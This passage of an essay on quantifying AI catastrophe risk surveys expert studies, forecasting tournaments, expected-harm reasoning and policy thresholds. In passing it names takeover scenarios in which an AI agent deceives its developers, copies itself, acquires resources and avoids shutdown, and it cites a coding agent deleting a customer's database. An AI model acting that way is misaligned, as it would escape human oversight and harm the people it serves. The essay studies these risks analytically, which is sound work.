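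One tool they discuss, the *Bayesian network*, could help when steps share a cause. It is a diagram of which events affect which others, with a conditional probability for every combination. In the earlier example, the network would include the world's carelessness as a separate event, and each step that happened would automatically raise the probability of the next. But a network can require many estimates. Carlsmith needed only six because he followed the one path on which every premise is true. A network of six yes-or-no events in which each depends on all the earlier ones needs 63, including the probability of disempowerment in futures where alignment turned out to be easy. Jackson and colleagues warn that getting well-calibrated numbers of this kind from experts is already difficult.

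## Rating the impact

Carlsmith combines six premises into a single probability of existential catastrophe. A future in which everyone dies counts the same toward that probability as one in which people survive but permanently lose control. Anyone comparing risks also needs to know each scenario's impact.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how severe the harm from 24 kinds of AI risk would be by 2030. Their paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is the full version of the study that MIT summarized, and it covers both misalignment and multi-agent risks. It also shows how much impact ratings depend on how researchers define harm.

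### What a rating has to specify

An agent that took control without killing anyone would score zero on a scale of deaths and close to the maximum on a scale of lost political freedom. Anyone asking about impact therefore has to specify which kinds of harm count. The scale in the study covers ten kinds, including deaths, financial loss, environmental damage, and the loss of privacy, rights or democracy.

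Ratings also depend on whether experts add up small losses. One expert in the study doubted that modest precautions could keep the losses from discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion in five years, enough for the study's top level, even if nothing in those years looked like a catastrophe.

Another expert asked what the harm should be compared with. Doctors estimate kidney function with a formula that overestimates it for some groups of patients, who then receive fewer transplants and are more likely to die waiting. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance would not cover, replacing the formula might prevent only some of the deaths attributed to it.

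Permanence matters especially for the single-agent scenario, because lasting harm is one of its conditions. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but most of the world returned to normal life within a few years, whereas extinction would be permanent.

The time span a rating covers can change it completely. In the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, people probably have their last plausible chance of controlling their future in December 2027, but the mass killing does not begin until mid-2030. A rating of the harm up to the end of 2029 would miss nearly all the deaths.

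Experts also need to know which countermeasures to assume. In the single-agent scenario, humans have by definition failed to stop the agent, so testing and monitoring mainly lower the scenario's probability. An expert who also lowers the impact rating because of these measures counts them twice. If precautions halve the chance of a takeover and the expert also halves the number of deaths, the expected harm falls by three-quarters instead of half. Only measures that would still help after a takeover should reduce the impact rating.

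### Why impact is hard to judge

Some respondents to the 2022 survey had already found impact more speculative than likelihood. Impact is hard to rate partly because doing so requires value judgments. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths are equivalent to the systematic suppression of voters, a question that expertise in AI does not help answer.

The top impact level in Saeri and colleagues' scale groups one million deaths with $100 billion in losses and the global collapse of democracy. The first two figures imply a value of $100,000 per life. Someone who valued a life at $10 million would put a million deaths at $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues suspect that permanent authoritarian rule might belong in the same category as more than 100 million deaths.

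The scale's ten kinds of harm also did not cover harm to AI systems, even though one of the 24 risks was the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer. Experts had instructions to adapt the human rights column for this risk, which several found difficult. Saeri and colleagues left the risk out of their main charts and warn readers not to take its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant.

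Impact is also hard to rate because it depends on politics and institutions. One expert in the study, for example, thought that coordinated campaigns using toxic content could do severe damage in places with weaker institutions, even if companies took precautions. An AI researcher may know whether an agent could shut down a country's electricity grid, but the number of deaths would depend on how long hospitals can run their generators, whether neighbouring countries send help and whether the government keeps order. Few people know enough about both AI and how governments handle emergencies to judge the whole sequence.

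### How the Delphi study worked

A Delphi study surveys experts in several rounds, letting them see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own. This one had rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. After reading other people's comments, one participant raised their rating of schools' and universities' vulnerability to multi-agent risks from minimal to high. The participant now reasoned that tutoring and content-writing agents could repeat one another's errors, and that several systems together could expose students' private data.

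Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. They came from 37 countries, though 79 percent were from Europe or North America. Only nine worked for leading AI companies. Saeri and colleagues chose them for their knowledge of particular risks and did not test their forecasting ability.

The study defined five levels of severity for each kind of harm. The levels for physical and financial harm were:

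| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion or more |

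The gap between $10 billion and $100 billion is a side effect of testing. The top level used to start at $10 billion, but test participants thought this was too low, and cybercrime already does more damage than that. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold without changing the level below, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level.

Experts divided 100 percentage points among the five impact levels, so someone could give a risk a 60 percent chance of substantial harm and a 17 percent chance of catastrophic harm. This lets experts express uncertainty, but it combines probability with impact. An expert who assigns most of the points to "negligible" may think that the event would be mild, or that it would be terrible but probably won't happen by 2030. The answers therefore cannot show how bad experts think a misaligned agent's takeover would be if it occurred.

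The bars in MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, show the average probability that experts gave to a catastrophe. The chart describes them as the percentage of experts who chose "catastrophic", which makes them easy to misread. A figure of 20 percent means that experts gave a catastrophe a 20 percent chance on average, not that one expert in five expected one.

### What the experts answered

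The experts rated the severity of each risk in their area of expertise twice, under different assumptions. Under *business as usual*, organizations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under *pragmatic mitigations*, they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short, so one expert may have imagined international limits on computing power while another imagined more safety tests.

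The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030, with the 95 percent confidence interval where the paper's text includes one. The expert count for each risk is the number who said they had expertise in it.

| Risk | Experts | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
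| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |
| Multi-agent risks | 109 | probably 5–18% | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts. Experts who agree closely can still be wrong, so a narrow interval does not mean the average is accurate.

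Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophic harm under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these probabilities into a chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks are probably correlated and nobody estimated that chance. If the risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85 percent. The categories also overlap. An agent that deceives its developers and copies itself onto other computers could count as both misalignment and a dangerous capability.

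Mitigations roughly halved the figure for misalignment. This might mean that experts considered misalignment fairly easy to reduce or expected some of the necessary work to happen. Risks with higher starting figures also have more room to fall. The study cannot separate these explanations.

### Misalignment and multi-agent risks

The two categories closest to this comparison are misalignment and multi-agent risks. Saeri and colleagues show the exact figures for multi-agent risks only in charts, and their text gives only limits. With mitigations, the probability must lie between 5 and 10 percent, because no risk fell below 5 percent and multi-agent risks are not among the five that stayed above 10. Under business as usual, it was probably no more than about 18 percent, because multi-agent risks are not on the list of largest reductions and so should have fallen by no more than 8 points.

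With mitigations, the 9 percent for misalignment is between one point below and four points above the figure for multi-agent risks. The choice of experts could easily account for a gap of that size, because even with 120 raters, the interval for dangerous capabilities under business as usual extends about five points on either side of the average.

The two categories also had different raters. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, and the totals do not show how many rated both categories. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists in a risk may be unusually worried about it. If misalignment specialists are generally more pessimistic than specialists in multi-agent systems, their category will look worse even if the risks are equally serious. A fairer comparison would include only experts who rated both categories and compare each person's two ratings.

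All the experts answered one question about the whole list, which asked for the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by power centralization, disinformation, loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities. Neither misalignment nor multi-agent risks reached the top five, but the question measured concern rather than probability.

Even with exact figures from the same people, we could not compare one agent with many, because the definition of misalignment covers any number of AI systems. One expert expected the next five years to bring many narrow agents with goals such as maximizing profit or running a power grid, and thought these would cause many small misalignments, so that expert's rating for misalignment was partly about a world of many agents. Another pointed out that a coding agent that deletes a customer's database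 is already acting against human goals, though it is far less powerful than Bostrom's superintelligence.

Experts also disagreed about what the multi-agent category contained. One considered interactions between agents "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate danger. That expert might count an attack by a thousand cooperating agents as a cyberattack and rate multi-agent risks low. Another worried less about the sudden takeoff of a first AGI than about many advanced systems working together faster than people could follow, and might rate multi-agent risks high because of the same attack.

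The ratings are weak evidence about which kind of scenario would be worse, and they don't show whether harm done by many agents would be easier to reverse than harm done by one. But they suggest that experts on both subjects thought a very large harm was possible within five years.

### What the top level hides

A catastrophe in this study can be much smaller than an existential one. Hurricane Katrina, which cost about a sixth of Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold, would have qualified on financial loss alone. The 17 percent for misalignment therefore includes expensive accidents from which the world would recover, so it is not the probability of an AI takeover.

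The top level has no upper limit, so it treats very different outcomes alike. As an invented example, suppose that one risk has a 17 percent chance of killing a million people and another has a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion. Multiplying probability by deaths gives the *expected deaths*:

0.17 × 1,000,000 = 170,000

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

The second risk has about 470 times as many expected deaths as the first. But both outcomes count as "catastrophic", so a chart of catastrophic probabilities would show 17 percent for the first risk and 1 percent for the second.

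Averaging the levels does not solve this. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, the study calculates average severity by numbering the levels 1 to 5 and weighting each number by its level's probability. A risk with probabilities of 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 percent for the five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, has an average severity of 2.55. Moving ten percentage points from negligible to minor raises the average to 2.65, and so does moving ten points from severe to catastrophic. But the first change adds some injuries, while the second could add hundreds of millions of expected deaths.

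False information ranked among the top five risks by average severity, at 3.44, while misalignment did not, even though experts gave misalignment a higher probability of catastrophic harm. For a reader worried about the worst outcomes, the probabilities of each severity level are therefore more useful than the average.

Raising the threshold for what counts as a catastrophe can greatly lower its estimated probability. In forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent, according to Saeri and colleagues. Those forecasts came from different people than the estimates with lower thresholds, so the threshold may explain only part of the gap.

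One remedy is to divide the top level. Saeri and colleagues decided against adding a level because experts already had many ratings to complete, which is reasonable for 24 risks and two sets of assumptions. A survey about one agent and many agents could go into more detail. It could ask experts to assume that a given scenario has happened, then divide 100 percent among outcomes such as fewer than 1 million deaths, 1 million to 800 million deaths, more than 800 million deaths with some survivors, and extinction. A separate question could cover how much freedom the survivors would have.

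### Whether to multiply probability by harm

Splitting the top level makes it possible to estimate expected deaths, but the result can depend heavily on one answer. Suppose an expert divides a 17 percent chance of catastrophe into 15 percent for an event that kills five million people and 2 percent for extinction. The smaller event contributes 750,000 expected deaths and extinction contributes 160 million. More than 99 percent of the total comes from the 2 percent estimate, which is probably the one the expert is least sure of.

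Ranking risks by expected harm is standard practice. According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, advises organizations to weight impact by likelihood. This works well for an insurer with thousands of similar policies, because past claims provide the probabilities and good years offset bad ones. It works less well for human extinction, which could happen only once and has no past cases from which to estimate a probability.

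The objection becomes stronger as the probability gets smaller and the harm gets larger. Thorstad's answers to Carlsmith's premises gave a probability of 0.00002 percent. If the catastrophe killed everyone alive, that would mean 1,600 expected deaths. If it also prevented a trillion future people from existing, and the expert counted each of them as a death, the total would be more than 200,000. The number of future people and the decision to count them this way are both guesses, but together they make a minor risk greater than a 17 percent chance of a million deaths. Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger can demand any sum of money by threatening a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the cost of paying.

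A defender of expected harm can reply that 1 or 2 percent is not a tiny probability. Many people insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. The rough estimates for the single-agent scenario, based on the 2020 shares, ran from 0.25 to 4 percent, or 20 million to 320 million expected deaths if everyone died. Both figures are far above 170,000, and the ranking would change only if the probability were below about 0.002 percent. The objection is therefore convincing against a calculation that relies on a one-in-a-billion chance, but much less so against most experts' estimates of AI risk.

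Another reply is to report the probability and the impact separately. An expert might give a 4 percent chance that one agent takes permanent control, and a 45 percent chance that, if it does, it kills everyone. A reader who accepts the first number but doubts the second can replace it, which would be impossible if the expert had published only the expected deaths. But a government still has to decide how much of its budget each risk deserves, so separate reporting only leaves the government to compare the risks. Arguably it should, because elected officials have a better claim than AI researchers to decide how to weigh deaths against the loss of democracy.

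Regulators can also set a limit on the probability they will tolerate. According to MIT, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most established risk management frameworks and would require measures to reduce it. By that standard, five of the 24 risks would still be unacceptable after pragmatic mitigations. But Saeri and colleagues use 10 percent only as a reference point and say that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks above or below it.

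A single limit also has the same weakness as a capped scale. It would allow a 9 percent chance of extinction but forbid an 11 percent chance of losing $100 billion. The limit therefore has to be stricter for worse harms. But if it falls in proportion to the number of deaths, it becomes a limit on expected deaths, which again means multiplying probability by impact.

Even so, a limit requires less precision than a ranking. If regulators tolerated a 10 percent chance of a million deaths over five years, a proportional limit for eight billion deaths would be 0.00125 percent. Spreading the lowest of the rough single-agent estimates, 0.25 percent, evenly over fifty years gives 0.025 percent for each five-year period, twenty times the limit. Regulators who regarded permanent loss of control as being as bad as eight billion deaths would not need to know whether 0.25 or 4 percent was correct, because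 they would need to act in either case. Thorstad's figure would fall below the limit, so they would still need to know why his estimate was so much lower than the others.

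## Finding out why the estimates differ

Thorstad's answers to Carlsmith's premises gave about one chance in five million, while Kokotajlo's total was 65 percent. People can differ this much because they have different outcomes in mind, expect different things to happen, or draw different conclusions from the same facts. It helps to find out which kind of disagreement it is, because clearer wording will not settle a dispute about facts, and new facts may not move someone who distrusts the whole line of argument.

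### How to test a disagreement

Differences in definition are the easiest explanation to check. One expert may be thinking of people losing control and another of extinction. Asking both experts about each outcome will show whether they really disagree.

A researcher can find a disagreement about facts by asking each expert how a near-future event would change their estimate. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 percent, and Bob, who puts it at 40 percent. Both would say 90 percent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1 percent if it did not, so they will nearly agree once 2030 comes. They differ now because Alice gives such growth a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it a 44 percent chance. Forecasters call a question that explains a disagreement in this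 way a *crux*.

A gap that remains after both tests suggests a difference in outlook, such as how far to trust an argument with many steps, but the experts may instead disagree about a fact that nobody asked about. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates over AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, also separates out causal and moral premises. For example, two people can agree that AI systems will seek power but disagree about the causal premise that this would lead to a takeover. Moral premises should not affect the probability of a clearly described event, but they affect whether someone counts an outcome as a catastrophe, as with Carlsmith's sixth premise.

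### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They competed in teams and could earn money for accurate forecasts and for persuading others.

The organizers couldn't reward people for correctly predicting extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the prize, so on the long-run questions they rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. This method, *reciprocal scoring*, has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some other settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. It relies on people who think harder getting closer to the truth and expecting others to do the same. If thinking harder doesn't help, the safest way to win is to choose the number others are likely to choose.

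The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12 and 2.13 percent. But the two groups' estimates overlapped. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 0.25 percent or less, which is below the superforecasters' median.

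Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even with the prizes. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested this was because many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before and had to absorb them while working on a dozen other questions. If he was right, a longer discussion of AI alone should have brought the groups closer.

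### Eight weeks of argument about AI

Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The researchers expected the 11 concerned participants to put an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned participants. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarize that person's views.

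The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Little of even this small convergence came from the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because policymakers and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. In a survey at the end, each side could state the other's best arguments quite accurately, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason the two groups disagreed.

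The definition of existential catastrophe was unusually narrow, covering only extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. An AI system that ruled eight billion people forever would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate partly because they had come to expect that kind of takeover, so the totals leave out much of the single-agent scenario.

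Other questions show how far the definition and the date explain the gap.

| Question | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final answers) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
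| Year by which AI has replaced humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The concerned group's figure is about 170 times the sceptics' in the first row and 32 times with the broader definition in the second. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether a few people would survive, but most of it is not. The two groups agreed that AI would become very capable this century.

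Their estimates were closest for the next thousand years, which suggests that they disagree a good deal about timing. But that question also covered milder outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, so the longer period may not be the only reason the estimates were closer.

### The questions expected to change minds

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly questions that would be answered by 2030, and made forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median probability was 25 percent in the concerned group and 1 percent among the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7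 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent.

A positive finding has little effect on that average because the sceptics thought it very unlikely. But such a finding would raise their median risk estimate tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, while the concerned group's would be 25 percent. The ratio between the groups would shrink from about 250 to 25, though the gap in percentage points would hardly change.

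Probability theory also limits how much forecasters can expect to change their minds. The average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal their current estimate. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can therefore see at most a 10 percent chance that new evidence will raise it to 1 percent. Forecasters like this expect small changes partly because they start from a low number, and not necessarily because they are stubborn.

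The two groups mostly cared about different questions. The concerned group's median estimate would be 6 percent if respected alignment researchers changed their views by 2030, and 32 percent if they did not. That change would make no difference to the median sceptic, who would pay much more attention to superforecasters changing their minds. Faster economic growth and compulsory testing of AI models, both common subjects in public debate, would make no difference to the median member of either group.

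Several cruxes together might explain much more than 5 percent of the gap, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would react to combinations of events. A crux can also mean different things to different people. "Avoiding shutdown" could describe a program that rents servers from several companies or one that breaks into a guarded data centre. A concerned participant who imagines the break-in and a sceptic who imagines the rented servers will react differently to the same announcement.

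Much of the remaining disagreement seems to come from differences in outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. Neither starting point is unreasonable, and events by 2030 are unlikely to refute either.

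### How earlier forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Test of AI progress | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
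| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists did better on AI, but this gives only limited support to their higher estimates of extinction. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as green technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. The people with the best short-term records did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. The four AI results are also probably closer to one observation than to four, because the same improvement in language models led to all of them.

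Anyone who gave a low estimate of risk because they expected slow progress should still raise that estimate. This may not apply to most sceptics in the follow-up, who already expected very capable AI by 2100 but doubted that it would kill everyone.

The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but individuals did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Those rules do well when most possible surprises don't happen. They would help little with the single-agent scenario, which would be a surprise by definition. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and specialists gave it 9 percent.

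### Why a takeover by one agent resists a number

The single-agent scenario has no past cases to count, so anyone estimating its probability has to choose a comparison, and no data can settle which one is better. The Spanish conquests suggest that a small force with better technology can win, while the history of machines suggests that machines don't seize power.

The scenario also depends on systems that nobody has built. Some researchers have estimated how much computing AGI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many calculations as a human brain. Even if their estimates are right, they don't help predict whether an agent's copies would share a goal, which may depend on training methods that nobody has invented yet.

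The scenario's steps would probably also be correlated. A sudden breakthrough at one laboratory would make its agent more capable, put the laboratory ahead of its rivals and give its staff less time for testing.

A forecast can prompt people to act in ways that change the outcome. If a warning of a 10 percent risk persuades governments to act, and no takeover happens, the forecast will look too high, although it may have been right when the forecaster made it.

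Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that feedback on existential risks comes slowly and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find. An AI takeover may leave nobody to compare the forecasts, and if none has happened by 2100, that will fit a forecast of 2 percent almost as well as one of 0.002 percent.

As with judging impact, each expert knows only part of the subject. When asked to forecast the price of computing power, one sceptic in the follow-up admitted to "operating completely outside of my area of expertise".

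### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from similar difficulties that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. Their argument has six main premises:

1. A government that imposes costs on people has to justify them to those who disagree, and a number is not a justification by itself.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways: by past cases, by a reliable theory or by a record of good judgement.
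3. No past event is similar enough to extinction from AI to provide a useful rate.
4. No theory of AI risk resembles the one for asteroids, where scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones.
5. Nobody can demonstrate good judgement about events that are so rare, so distant and so unlike anything forecasters have predicted before.
6. The estimates are probably too high, because people who expect AI to be extremely powerful are more likely to study it and then mostly hear from others who agree.

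For the fifth premise, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster had the better score. So we cannot tell from someone's good record on elections whether their 1 percent should be one in a million.

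Part of their case for the sixth premise is weaker. They argue that forecasters have an incentive to report the top of their range, because the scoring rule penalizes anyone who gave a very low probability to something that happens. But suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 1 percent. She gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5 percent. This is fifty times the lower figure, but it follows from her beliefs, so she is not exaggerating.

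One reply to the whole argument is that decisions imply probabilities even if nobody states them. Suppose a government values preventing an AI takeover at $100 trillion, and a $1 billion testing programme would reduce the probability of a takeover by a tenth. The programme is worth its cost if that probability is above 0.01 percent. A government that accepts these figures but refuses to pay is acting as if the probability were lower. The reply is correct that governments cannot avoid the question of how likely a takeover is, but it does not show that experts can answer it.

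*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that words such as "negligible" also express probabilities, only less clearly. Mistakes are easier to find in numbers than in such words, as an example in the post unintentionally shows. In the example, someone puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a cyberattack that they give a 1 percent chance. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate.

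The same post defends forecasts that change over time. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45 percent by 28 January and 70 percent by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. These forecasts were useful when newspapers were contradicting one another, but wars have many precedents and the outcome was known within weeks. The example therefore supports forecasting AI incidents over the next year much more than forecasting a takeover by 2100.

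The post also recommends tracking who predicts shorter-term developments correctly and trusting those people more. The tournament's results give this little support so far, since accuracy on short-term questions was not associated with any particular view of long-term risk. Short-term questions are still useful in themselves. For example, a government can investigate whether agents can resist being shut down without first having a theory of how AI might cause extinction.

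Some critics of such forecasts object mainly to the false precision of a single number, so a range is a reasonable compromise for them. Narayanan and Kapoor would still ask what justifies the range's upper and lower limits. They are right that no government should defend a burdensome restriction by quoting one expert's estimate. But they also accept that some policies make sense across a range of estimates, and governments need a range to identify those policies.

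### Reporting a wide range and acting on it

A report has to specify whether its range shows the spread of experts' answers, one expert's own uncertainty, or the margin of error around an average, which can be narrow even when the experts disagree widely. A clear statement, with invented numbers, might read: "Twenty experts estimated the probability that one AI agent, including copies that share its goal, will take permanent control by 2050. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.05 to 5 percent, the median was 0.4 percent, and two experts gave less than 0.001 percent." The report should also list the main assumptions. Jackson and colleagues describe a method of this kind for AI, which places risks in bands and records the assumptions and uncertainties behind each.

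A single high estimate can dominate an average. If nine experts say 0.05 percent and a tenth says 5 percent, the mean is about 0.55 percent, eleven times what the other nine said. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates warns that means are misleading when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and prefers to show the whole distribution. Someone who thinks each of the ten experts is equally likely to be right should still act on the mean, but a report should give the individual estimates alongside it.

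A range also doesn't show how much an expert knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) compares the problem to rolling a die after seeing only three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable guess at the probability of a star is one in three. But only one side in six definitely has a star, a figure Lohn calls Belief, and as many as four in six could have one, which he calls Plausibility. The difference between the two measures ignorance. He recommends that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

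The answers could change how readers interpret a disagreement. Lohn shows that the sceptics' estimate of 0.1 percent and the concerned group's 25 percent are mathematically compatible with equally strong evidence for a catastrophe, if the sceptics also had strong evidence against it and the concerned group thought they knew almost nothing. But he thinks the groups' arguments suggest that they did differ about the evidence for catastrophe.

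His method is unreliable when an analyst has to guess what experts meant. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85 and 80 percent represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 percent. If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, it is only 3 or 4 percent, depending on the formula. The extra questions are therefore more useful than the calculations, at least until experts have practice in answering them.

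A decision-maker with estimates ranging from 0.05 to 5 percent can first work out how high the probability must be for each measure to be worth its cost. The table uses invented measures and the same value as before for preventing a takeover, $100 trillion, which is roughly a year of world economic output.

| Measure | Cost | Reduction in the probability | Worth the cost if the probability is above |
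|---|---|---|---|
| More safety testing | $1 billion | One tenth | 0.01% |
| International inspection of large data centres | $100 billion | One fifth | 0.5% |
| A long worldwide halt to advanced AI | $10 trillion | One half | 20% |

Testing is worth its cost at every probability in the range and the halt at none, so only the decision about inspections depends on which experts are right. The value placed on the outcome can matter even more than the probability. If the takeover would kill eight billion people and the government valued each life at $10 million, every threshold would be 800 times lower, and even the halt would be worth its cost at 0.05 percent. The reductions are also guesses, and a government should check how much the answer changes when they change.

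When the threshold falls inside the range of estimates, a government can start with the cheap and reversible parts of a measure, such as a register of large data centres, and agree in advance on what evidence would justify the rest. Good evidence to choose would be a finding that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. This finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent, above the 0.5 percent threshold for inspections. The concerned group's estimate was already above that threshold, so both groups could then support inspections, even though their estimates would still differ by a factor of 25.

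## Judging whether one agent or many is likelier and worse

Whether a government should prepare mainly for one powerful AI agent or for many depends on how likely and how harmful each scenario is. Which scenario is likelier depends mostly on whether one system could get far ahead of all the others.

### Reasons to expect one system to pull ahead

Good's 1965 argument is still the main one for expecting one dominant agent rather than many. If AI speeds up AI research, whoever has the best AI improves fastest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. A company that built such AI slightly before its competitors could end up far ahead of them. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported a stronger claim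 from AI industry leaders, that machines were beginning to accelerate their own evolution. That claim needs checking because these leaders also have products to sell.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. The company acknowledged that the industry has no standard way to measure this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic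 says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

Claude might be leading the easiest quarter of the work, so the share it leads doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff trying to measure that, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores on the company's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, and saw no significant bottleneck to further progress.

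Secrecy could protect a lead gained this way. The models behind the speed-up finished training between July and October, and Anthropic had not released them. Anthropic also removed much of METR's evidence from the published report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the material was commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

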